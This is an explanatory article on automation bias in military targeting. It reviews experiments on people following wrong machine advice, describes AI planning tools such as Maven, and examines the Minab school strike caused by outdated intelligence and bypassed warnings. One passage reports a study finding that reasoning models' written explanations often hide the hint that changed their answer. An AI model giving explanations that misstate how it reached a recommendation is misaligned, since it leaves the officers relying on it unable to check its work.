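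The KGB's files from the period remain closed to most researchers. The monthly RYaN summaries that Schaefer and colleagues published cover only August 1986 to April 1989. In them, KGB analysts correctly described Able Archer 87 as an exercise in which NATO simulated the move from peace to war. The summary for November 1983 is still missing. It could show how the analysts described Able Archer 83 to their superiors.

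## How often do people follow wrong advice from a machine?

Soviet leaders may have believed the KGB's strength index partly because a computer produced it, but no record shows what they would have believed without the computer. In experiments, researchers can make that comparison by choosing when a machine gives wrong advice, counting how many people follow it, and testing a similar group without the machine. The results range from nearly everyone following the wrong advice to no measurable effect.

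### Students in a simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did simulated flight tasks with and without a computerised monitor. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students, tested one at a time, used a joystick to keep an on-screen symbol on a moving target. They also had to watch gauges and a map, and press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Each student faced 100 such events over eight short flights.

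Half the students had an aid that displayed messages about these events and recommended an action. The researchers told them that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and map were always right. For six events the aid displayed nothing, and for another six its message contradicted the gauges or the map.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events (omission errors), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong messages (commission errors), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

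Even so, the aid improved the overall score. In the table, the number of wrong-message events that the unaided students handled correctly is their total minus their other results.

| Type of event | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct message | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events with no message | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong message | 2.1 | about 6 |
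| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

According to the published abstract, the unaided participants outperformed the others, but in these figures they did so only on the 12 events where the aid failed. Participants with the aid handled about 11 more routine events correctly, and about six fewer of those 12. That is a good trade in a simulator, but it could be a terrible one for an air-defence crew if the routine events are harmless tracks and one of the six is an airliner.

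The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, and the students who used it scored almost exactly 88, so they added almost nothing as a check on it. If they had handled the 12 events the aid got wrong as well as the unaided students did, they would have scored about 95.

On average, the students underestimated the aid, so too much faith in its accuracy does not explain these mistakes. The aid announced 94% of events, and 94% of its messages were right, but the students put both figures at about 82%. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map tended to make more errors. Many students probably skipped checking the messages because it took attention away from the joystick, even though they knew the aid could be wrong.

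In a second experiment, with 144 students, participants followed 54% of the wrong messages, and two-person crews did no better than people working alone.

Pilots made the same mistake as students who had nothing at stake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Almost all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

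### Knowledge of AI and reliance on it

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a military task and a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones and practised five times with feedback. They then had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

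After each answer, most participants received advice from what the survey described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey also described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their answer or change it. They changed it 23% of the time. They changed most often for the human when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing.

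Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. People who know nothing about AI may be wary of it. A little knowledge can make them overconfident (the Dunning-Kruger effect), and with more knowledge they learn when to doubt the output. Horowitz and Kahn tested this by combining participants' factual knowledge of AI, experience with it and familiarity with the subject into one score. Their model predicted that people with the lowest score would change their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, rising to a peak of 25% for people with middling scores and falling to 16% for those with the highest.

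This curve combines responses to right and wrong advice, so it measures how much people relied on the advice rather than how often they were wrong. Someone who ignored every recommendation would score zero, but that would be no better than following every one. Other results suggest that people who knew more about AI made better changes to their answers. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a wrong answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

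The top of the curve is based on only the 25 participants who answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Most were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would have given them 2.5. A person who is guessing loses nothing by taking someone else's guess, so many of the changed answers may not have been due to bias.

### Cadets at West Point

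In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports the results for the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
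|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted prediction for trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The first two rows differ mainly because they use different denominators. The first row gives percentages of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The second row comes from a statistical model of 870 trials, all with wrong AI advice, and adjusts for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, sex and age. The second row's figures better show how often people follow wrong advice once they receive it. They are uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

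The third row probably overstates algorithm aversion. If about half the trials had correct advice, both groups "rejected" it about nine times in ten. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. However, 702 people doing five rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, would produce about 1,560 trials with any AI advice. The table lists 1,592 trials, far more than should have had contradictory advice. The count therefore seems to include people who were already right, received correct advice and kept their answer. If so, the true rate of aversion is unknown, and the rates for following wrong advice are too low because they include people who were already wrong and had no correct answer to give up.

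It is also hard to say why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest, without claiming proof, that West Point's training in decision-making and AI helped. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. But the cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, with 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%, so they had more reason to trust their own judgement. In the statistical model, neither practice scores nor AI background predicted who would follow wrong advice. This does not support the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets, although a model that assumes a straight-line effect could miss a curved one like that found by Horowitz and Kahn.

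The cadets were not commanders, and they took a survey of about 12 minutes with no lives at stake. Fewer than half of those invited completed it. The public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets and before chatbots were in wide use. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft's shape does not depend on knowing about technology.

The survey also could not detect omission errors, such as a targeting officer overlooking an outdated record because the software raised no alert. Every participant answered before receiving advice, and those who received none had no chance to revise their answer.

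### Why accurate aids make people less vigilant

In a 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with erratic ones. Part of the reason may be that people who often see an aid fail learn what its failures look like and keep checking for them.

Suppose an officer reviews 1,000 recommendations a month. The table's figures for the share of errors caught are assumptions, chosen to show how the effect works.

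| Aid's error rate | Errors a month | Share the officer catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 20% | 0.8 |

The worst aid makes about three errors a day, which gives the officer plenty of practice at catching them, and each has a 10% chance of getting through. The best aid makes one error a month, but the officer has an 80% chance of missing it and may never find out.

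The total still falls, so the more accurate aid is safer in this example. It would not be safer if the officer using the less accurate aid had been excellent at catching its errors. An officer who caught 99% of them would miss only one a month, compared with the four missed in the second row.

A bigger danger is that the error rate may suddenly rise. If an enemy learns to fool the best aid and raises its error rate to 1 in 10, an officer who still catches only 20% of errors will let through 80 a month, while an officer who had used the worst aid all along would let through 10. An aid's record in quiet months is a poor guide to its safety in a crisis, when the data may look different and the officer has had no practice in doubting the aid.

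Skitka's results partly fit this explanation. The more often students thought the aid gave wrong instructions, the fewer errors of both kinds they made. But this is only a correlation, and it may exist because students who checked more carefully noticed more of the wrong messages.

### When people ignore good advice

People also reject advice that would help them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues, which found that people relied too little on AI more often than they relied on it too much, though this varied widely by setting. The paper also cites work showing that judges ignored helpful bail recommendations and that doctors changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's suggestion.

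In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each trainee played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip a stranger appeared, carrying a gun or something harmless such as a camera or phone, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels on objects, like those image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

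The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong. In one set of clips, the trainees chose correctly far less often when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, so they made many errors that accurate labels could have prevented. But with only 81 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Dobos and colleagues note that they had warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong, and that people tend to trust what they can see for themselves. The warning cannot be the whole explanation, because Skitka's students received a similar one and still followed most of the wrong messages. The trainees could watch the stranger directly and had nothing else to do, while the students were busy with a joystick, and the aid often alerted them to an event before they had noticed it. The participants in the aircraft surveys, who followed wrong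 advice less often than the students, had already committed to an answer. None of these experiments isolates the effect of workload or of answering first, but both probably matter. A Patriot operator or a targeting analyst is more like Skitka's students, in that much of what they know about a target comes from the software.

The experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel also found algorithm aversion. These appear to be the experiments in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which used a close replica of an AI decision aid for military targeting. Aversion was especially strong when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier on Security.

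Some of that reluctance may have been good judgment. Suppose the software is right about nine targets in ten, and striking a wrong target does ten times as much harm as striking a right one does good. Approving all ten recommendations would then do nine units of good and ten of harm. An officer who refused them would be acting sensibly, even if the software identified targets better than the officer could. To show that such a refusal reflects bias, researchers need to know both how accurate the software was and how much harm the officer was trying to avoid.

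The same abstract reports that explaining the software's recommendations reduced the aversion. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of research on AI advice, concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often do not make decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias.

Most evidence on senior officers is about what they say they trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. Each officer read descriptions of a fictional war in which the US Army used a new AI technology, and rated their trust in the technology. The descriptions varied in nine features, including the technology's precision, the degree of human control and the number of civilian deaths.

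On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and AI shared control, and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 when the number of deaths was highest. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is.

Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. The results do show that the officers thought about the conditions for trust. But the survey gave them no recommendations to accept or reject, and Lushenko acknowledges that it did not reproduce the stress and lack of sleep of a real crisis. The airline pilots shut down an engine because of a single false message, and they too gave careful answers on their questionnaire afterward.

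## What do AI planning tools produce, and why is it hard to check?

The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the simulator had five other indicators in front of them. An officer who receives a proposed target from an AI planning tool may have nothing else to check it against, because the picture, the label and the list of possible strikes all come through the same program.

### The Maven Smart System

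The main American tool of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a survey of public information by the think tank CSIS, describes software that gathers military data onto one map, uses AI to pick out possible targets, and lets staff plan and order strikes from the same screen. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown since.

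All US combatant commands use Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that NATO's version became fully operational on 22 June 2026. The US Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). These users may not all have the same tool. A Pentagon official who answered questions for DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) did not say whether every command had the newest features.

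### One target, from image to strike

Suppose a drone films a truck-mounted missile launcher parked under trees. CSIS's account of the Pentagon's demonstrations, together with Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, suggests roughly this sequence:

1. A computer-vision model, which has learned from labelled pictures, draws a yellow box around the vehicle and labels it.
2. An analyst accepts, corrects or rejects the label.
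3. The launcher appears on a shared map alongside other targets and friendly forces.
4. An officer selects it. The software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it, and the officer compares their distance, fuel needs and time to strike.
5. The software passes the request up the chain of command for approval.
6. The officer orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

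The last steps before a strike can be very short. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports a Palantir representative's example in which the software sent a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile.

Targets such as headquarters and barracks come instead from lists that Central Command has compiled over decades from satellite images and other intelligence, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Military lawyers scrutinise the lists, and staff review the targets again a day or two before a strike. Maven can match a listed target with a weapon as quickly as it matches a launcher that a drone found that morning, even if the listing relies on a photograph that is years old.

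When a commander looks at the screen, the target already appears as a symbol on a map, with a label, a picture and a ranked list of ways to hit it. Classified versions of the screen may show more.

### Ukrainian tools and draft plans

Ukrainian forces use battle-management tools such as Delta, which puts reports from drones, satellites and troops on a shared map, and Kropyva, a tablet program for artillery units that can suggest targets from drone footage. Ukraine has also used Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines satellite, radar, acoustic and social media data. According to *Stop Saying "AI"*, MetaConstellation users can set rules that trigger an alert and ask the system in plain English to clarify a recommendation. The paper warns that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny. It also says it is unclear how reliable Clearview AI's facial-recognition system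 is. Clearview offered the system to Ukraine after collecting two billion pictures from Russian social media.

Other tools draft whole plans, which officers call courses of action. A planner describes the mission, the terrain and the forces on both sides, and a language model returns one or more plans for where and when each unit should go. The US Army is developing a research tool of this type, COA-GPT. Soldiers can direct it by drawing on a shared map, because conveying a commander's intent to a machine is a major difficulty, according to the US Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. For example, a model instructed to take a bridge from the enemy by dawn might propose shelling it, which could destroy the bridge when troops needed to cross it.

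A plan is harder to check than a target. An analyst can compare a target's label with a photograph, but someone checking a draft plan has to work through its routes, fuel and timings and guess how the enemy would respond, which is much of the work the tool is meant to save. Leaders of the U.S. Army's new command system nonetheless describe their goal as "human decisions at machine speed", according to the Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*.

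### Records that lose their date and origin

Before Maven, analysts sometimes worked from printouts from terminals in different places. This was slow, but they knew which machine each fact came from. On a merged map, last week's satellite image and a ten-year-old database entry can appear as the same kind of symbol unless the designers keep the date and source attached.

Merging can also make one fact look like several. Suppose an analyst labelled a building as a barracks in 2015, and others later copied the label into two more databases. A user who finds three matching records may think three sources agree. If the building has since become a clinic, all three records are wrong.

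Reviewers may see nothing suspicious in such a record. In Albergotti's account of the bombing of Iran, people with outdated information had little reason to doubt a target unless they compared old satellite photographs with current ones. Access rules can make the problem worse. Probasco writes that Maven can restrict data and change the display according to a user's role or clearance. That protects secrets, but an officer could have to approve a target without permission to see the intelligence behind it.

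Some context never enters the data. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, writes that the outputs of such systems lack the context people need to understand changing human behaviour. For example, the data may show a crowd outside a building but not whether it is a military unit or a queue for bread.

### Classifiers in unfamiliar conditions

A classifier's accuracy depends on how closely new images resemble the ones it learned from. Probasco reports that soldiers working on Maven noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and the developers improved it. The Army's practice of revising the software every 90 days worked well here. But errors are harder to detect in a war, because nobody can check the results against known target locations as they can in an exercise, and an enemy can repaint vehicles or build decoys.

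Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that Maven was about 80% accurate at identifying people, vehicles and types of building a week into its first combat trials in 2017. This figure is hard to interpret because it may leave out false detections. If a video shows ten trucks, and the software finds eight of them but also labels ten rocks as trucks, it has found 80% of the trucks, but 56% of its detections are wrong. CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since its 2023–2024 exercises but gives no current error rate.

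### What a score of 0.94 means

Image classifiers usually attach a confidence score to each label. Many of them calculate it with a formula called softmax, which turns the network's raw value *z* for each category into scores that add up to 1:

score for a category = e^*z* for that category / the sum of e^*z* for all categories

With raw values of 5 for "launcher", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "bus", the score for "launcher" is 148.4 / (148.4 + 7.4 + 2.7), or 0.94. This score compares the three categories with one another and does not mean that 94% of such labels are right. A crane, which fits none of the categories, would still get three scores that add up to 1.

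Engineers can check how closely a network's confidence scores match how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that networks were often overconfident, and that a simple rescaling of the scores corrected much of the problem. But engineers fit the rescaling to test images, so it may fail when conditions change.

Test scores can also mislead when the target is rare, as missiles were for Patriot crews in 2003. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of launchers and 10% of ordinary trucks. In a test with 500 of each, 90% of its alerts are right. In a district with 10 launchers and 9,990 trucks, it flags 9 launchers and 999 trucks, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are right.

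### Explanations from language models

Maven also includes language models, which summarise documents, answer questions and look for patterns in thousands of detections. An officer who doubts a recommendation can ask for the reasons and may get a clear paragraph within seconds.

A language model writes the explanation for its recommendation by predicting likely text, so it is not a log of the underlying calculation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are now old, and the questions were not military, but the result is a good reason not to treat a fluent explanation as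 proof of how a model reached its recommendation. An officer with enough time would learn more by reading the original intelligence report.

The model behind the explanations can also change. Maven relied on Anthropic's Claude until a contract dispute in 2026, when the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude from their military products. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. A replacement may fail in different ways, so staff who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes would have to learn to spot new ones.

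### Options that never reach the list

A ranked list can mislead even when every figure on it is correct. Suppose the software ranks ways of hitting the launcher by speed and displays the top three: a fighter 6 minutes away, a rocket battery that needs 9 minutes, and another fighter 14 minutes away. A drone with a much smaller warhead needs 25 minutes, so it comes fourth and does not appear. The software cannot rank the option of waiting for the launcher to leave the village, because that option has no strike time.

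CSIS writes that Maven shows information about civilian populations in the same interface as the strike options, but CSIS does not explain whether the ranking of those options uses that information. *Stop Saying "AI"* warns that decision aids can undermine careful judgment through framing effects, in which the way a choice is presented changes what people choose. An officer who sees three strike options is likely to ask which one is best, and may not ask whether to strike at all.

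### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The comparison between 20 people using Maven and more than 2,000 in 2003 comes from Probasco, whose team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched a development exercise in June 2023. The 20 people belonged to the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which was taking part in the Scarlet Dragon exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. The exercises are good evidence of how fast a small staff can work, but much weaker evidence of how often it would choose the wrong building in a city.

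Other estimates are lower. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led the corps's work on Maven, said it let a staff one-tenth the usual size plan a campaign as large as the Iraq War. In a book cited by CSIS, an anonymous official credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. These figures measure different things, but the saving appears large in all of them.

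### Fourteen minutes for each target

The saving becomes dangerous if the number of targets grows faster than the number of reviewers. Suppose a force strikes 1,000 targets in a day, and 20 reviewers each work one 12-hour shift. Together they have 14,400 minutes (20 × 12 × 60), or about 14 minutes per target. If 1% of the entries are wrong, there are 10 errors a day, and reviewers who catch nine in ten will miss one. The table shows the results for other workloads, and for reviewers who catch only half the errors.

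| Targets a day | Minutes for each | Wrong entries (1%) | Left if reviewers catch 90% | Left if reviewers catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 50 | 5 | 25 |

Reviewers with three minutes probably catch fewer errors than reviewers with two hours, so the true result may move right as well as down in the table. Extra time helps little if reviewers can see only the merged record, because they would still miss nearly all of its errors.

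US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Staff had probably vetted many of them in advance, so the 14 minutes are not an estimate of the review time there. Army leaders hope to go faster, and Probasco reports a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. That would give 20 people 72 seconds for each decision. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

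### The case for the tools

Without such tools, nobody looks at much of the data. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some American drones filmed around the clock, but no analyst watched the footage. The technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. A classifier with a known error rate may be much better than no search, especially if it finds an ambulance or a refugee column that everyone would otherwise have missed.

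The older process also produced mistakes. Staff moved detections by hand through eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. Anyone who copies coordinates that often will eventually swap two digits. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, recalled that people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. At that rate, an analyst on a 10-hour shift had 18 minutes for analysis. Software that halved the gathering time would leave more than five hours for analysis.

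Some uses of AI carry less risk than targeting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues for using AI in ammunition resupply and in planning daily air missions. That planning now follows a 72-hour timeline. CSET expects AI to make the work faster and require fewer people without any loss of human judgment, though it acknowledges new risks.

Commanders decide whether the spare hours go to judgment. They could use all the time saved for more strikes, or they could require someone to compare the latest photograph with an older one before every strike on a building and still work faster than commanders did in 2003. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, partly because people validate the AI's labels. That is possible, but in the experiments on automation bias, many people followed wrong advice even when they could easily have checked it.

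### Tools that act by themselves

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, but do not select or strike targets by themselves. Even so, software that searches without being asked has more influence over what commanders consider.

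The dangers of lost dates, misleading scores and missing options arise just as easily with a program that only answers when someone clicks on it as with an agent. Agents are harder to check because they take more steps, often with nobody watching.

People in the field disagree about what the agents can do. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) quotes Vishal Sikka, a former software executive, who argues that some tasks require more computation than a language model can perform. This limits what a model can do in a short answer, but it can do more computation by writing out longer working or running other programs. Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company, has seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, and worries more about confident agents that nobody supervises. A defence intelligence official outside the programme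 told Defense One that many Pentagon offices were beginning to deploy agents. The official was enthusiastic about them but said that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge and that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

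## What went wrong in the strike on the Minab school?

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town near the Strait of Hormuz. More than 150 people died, most of them children. US forces were using Maven to prepare strikes that day, and they apparently meant to hit the Revolutionary Guard naval base next to the school. An old intelligence record still listed the school building as military.

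The US government has confirmed little of this. Nearly everything known about the error comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, and some of it is available only in one news outlet's summary of another's reporting.

### The morning of the strike

The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that teachers were trying to end the school day early. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and when the news reached Minab, the staff called parents to pick up their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing.

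Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian deaths in war, quotes a teacher who saw the first missile hit the school steps at about 11:16 and another hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said the principal moved some pupils to the prayer room and telephoned parents between the explosions, which suggests a longer gap. The second missile also hit the prayer room.

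Airwars counts at least two missiles, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports three. The school was one of several buildings hit. Satellite images show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

Reports of the death toll also differ. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cited state media reports that 168 children and 14 teachers died, but other accounts give 168 as the total.

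| Source | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| State media, as quoted by CNN | 182 | 168 |
| State media, in other accounts | 168 | Not given separately |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, 9 April | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |

The Airwars figure is the most reliable, because Airwars researchers identified all 157 people by name and looked for sources independent of the government. The prosecutor's count is almost the same. The figure of 182 probably arose when someone mistook the total of 168 for the number of children and added the teachers.

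### What the United States has admitted

The United States has officially said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base and that the Pentagon is investigating. President Donald Trump first blamed Iran. In late June he said, "I don't think it was us," and in July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause.

The evidence of American responsibility is strong. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting buildings beside the school, and a specialist interviewed in a report carried by WYSU (2026) said that no other country in the conflict uses Tomahawks. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the military's initial investigation pointed to a US strike.

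According to Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, military analysts finished the first two stages of a damage assessment within a week, and the results indicated that the United States was responsible. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) would normally examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence in a third stage, but by early July nobody had ordered it. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a strike and said the Pentagon was "in damage control". Another official told Cohen that a separate investigation, led by an officer from outside Central Command, had replaced the third stage.

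That officer submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it for further review. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were holding back the officer's report until after the 3 November elections. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

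### A school on the target list

The school building had once belonged to the base. An Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times found that a wall appeared between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, satellite images showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website.

In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the building had become a school and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a similar account and said the people who prepared targets did not know the building was a school. Central Command then worked out the coordinates from outdated DIA data, according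 to CNN's sources.

The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In 2020, Congress's auditors had warned about long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

The DIA's priorities also affected which records stayed current. The New York Times (2026) reports that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the agency, which focused on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea.

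Old imagery only partly explains what went wrong. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, says the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, at least a year after the playground became visible. Either the imagery was older than reported, or someone looked at a picture of a school and left the military label in place. The second possibility is hard to dismiss, because the Los Angeles Times reported that officials had reviewed the site several times but nobody had updated the database.

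### Warnings that commanders bypassed

In July, three unnamed sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. The sources said commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

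According to 袁 (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a Chinese account of the same CNN report, Pentagon leaders kept pressing for more targets, so analysts first updated the records of the most immediate threats, such as missile launchers and aircraft. When the war began, many lower-priority records, including the school's, were still out of date, some by ten years. An image from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the school's yard.

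It made sense to start with the launchers because they can move and fire, but the same reasoning suggests that the unchecked buildings could have waited. A naval compound can't move. Its boats and crews can leave once a war has started, though, and commanders may have wanted to hit them first. It is not publicly known whether anyone weighed the advantage of striking early against the risk of using a ten-year-old record.

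US procedure also includes target vetting, an optional check that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting.

### From ten people to one

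The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm might also have caught the mistake. The Pentagon set them up after a series of deadly strikes on civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to Michigan Public (2026), the teams helped planners confirm that targets were military, compiled lists of sites not to strike, and sometimes suggested smaller weapons. Hegseth cut these teams by about 90%.

Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Erfan runs an openly partisan newsletter, but the figures come from a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review. No civilian-harm specialist looked at the Minab site before the strike.

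The cut could have left far less time to check each target. As a rough calculation, suppose Central Command had known 1,000 of its targets four working weeks before the war. Ten people working eight hours a day would have had 1,600 hours, or 96 minutes for each target, which is ample time to find a recent satellite image and a school's website. One person would have had less than 10 minutes.

The larger team might still have missed the error. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre in 2024, told the Associated Press that the no-strike list was already well known to be out of date when he worked there. The analyst's note had also gone unseen for years before Hegseth took office. The cuts stopped the centre's work on updating the list and removed people who might have noticed the error, but they did not create it.

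### An alert that never came

Maven cut some of the work on target lists from hours to minutes for the staff preparing the first day's 1,000 or more strikes. According to Erfan's account of the Bloomberg report, some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Maven did not flag any such problem for Minab.

If the staff approved the Minab target, or let it pass, because they saw no flag, they made an omission error, as the students in Skitka's experiment often did. But Maven may not have had a function for raising such a flag. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

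The difference matters because a missing alert is informative only if the software checks for the problem. Suppose one target record in 100 is dangerously wrong. If the software flags 90% of the wrong records and none of the good ones, an unflagged record has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If the software doesn't check for such errors, the chance is still 1 in 100, but the record looks the same on the screen.

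CNN's account complicates this explanation, because commanders who knew that the records were out of date and went ahead disregarded a correct warning rather than being misled by the lack of one. Both accounts could be true of different people, since a senior commander might have waived the warnings while someone further down assumed that Maven would catch anything serious. The warnings may also have been too general to help, since nobody could tell from a notice that Iranian records needed updating which of them failed to show a school.

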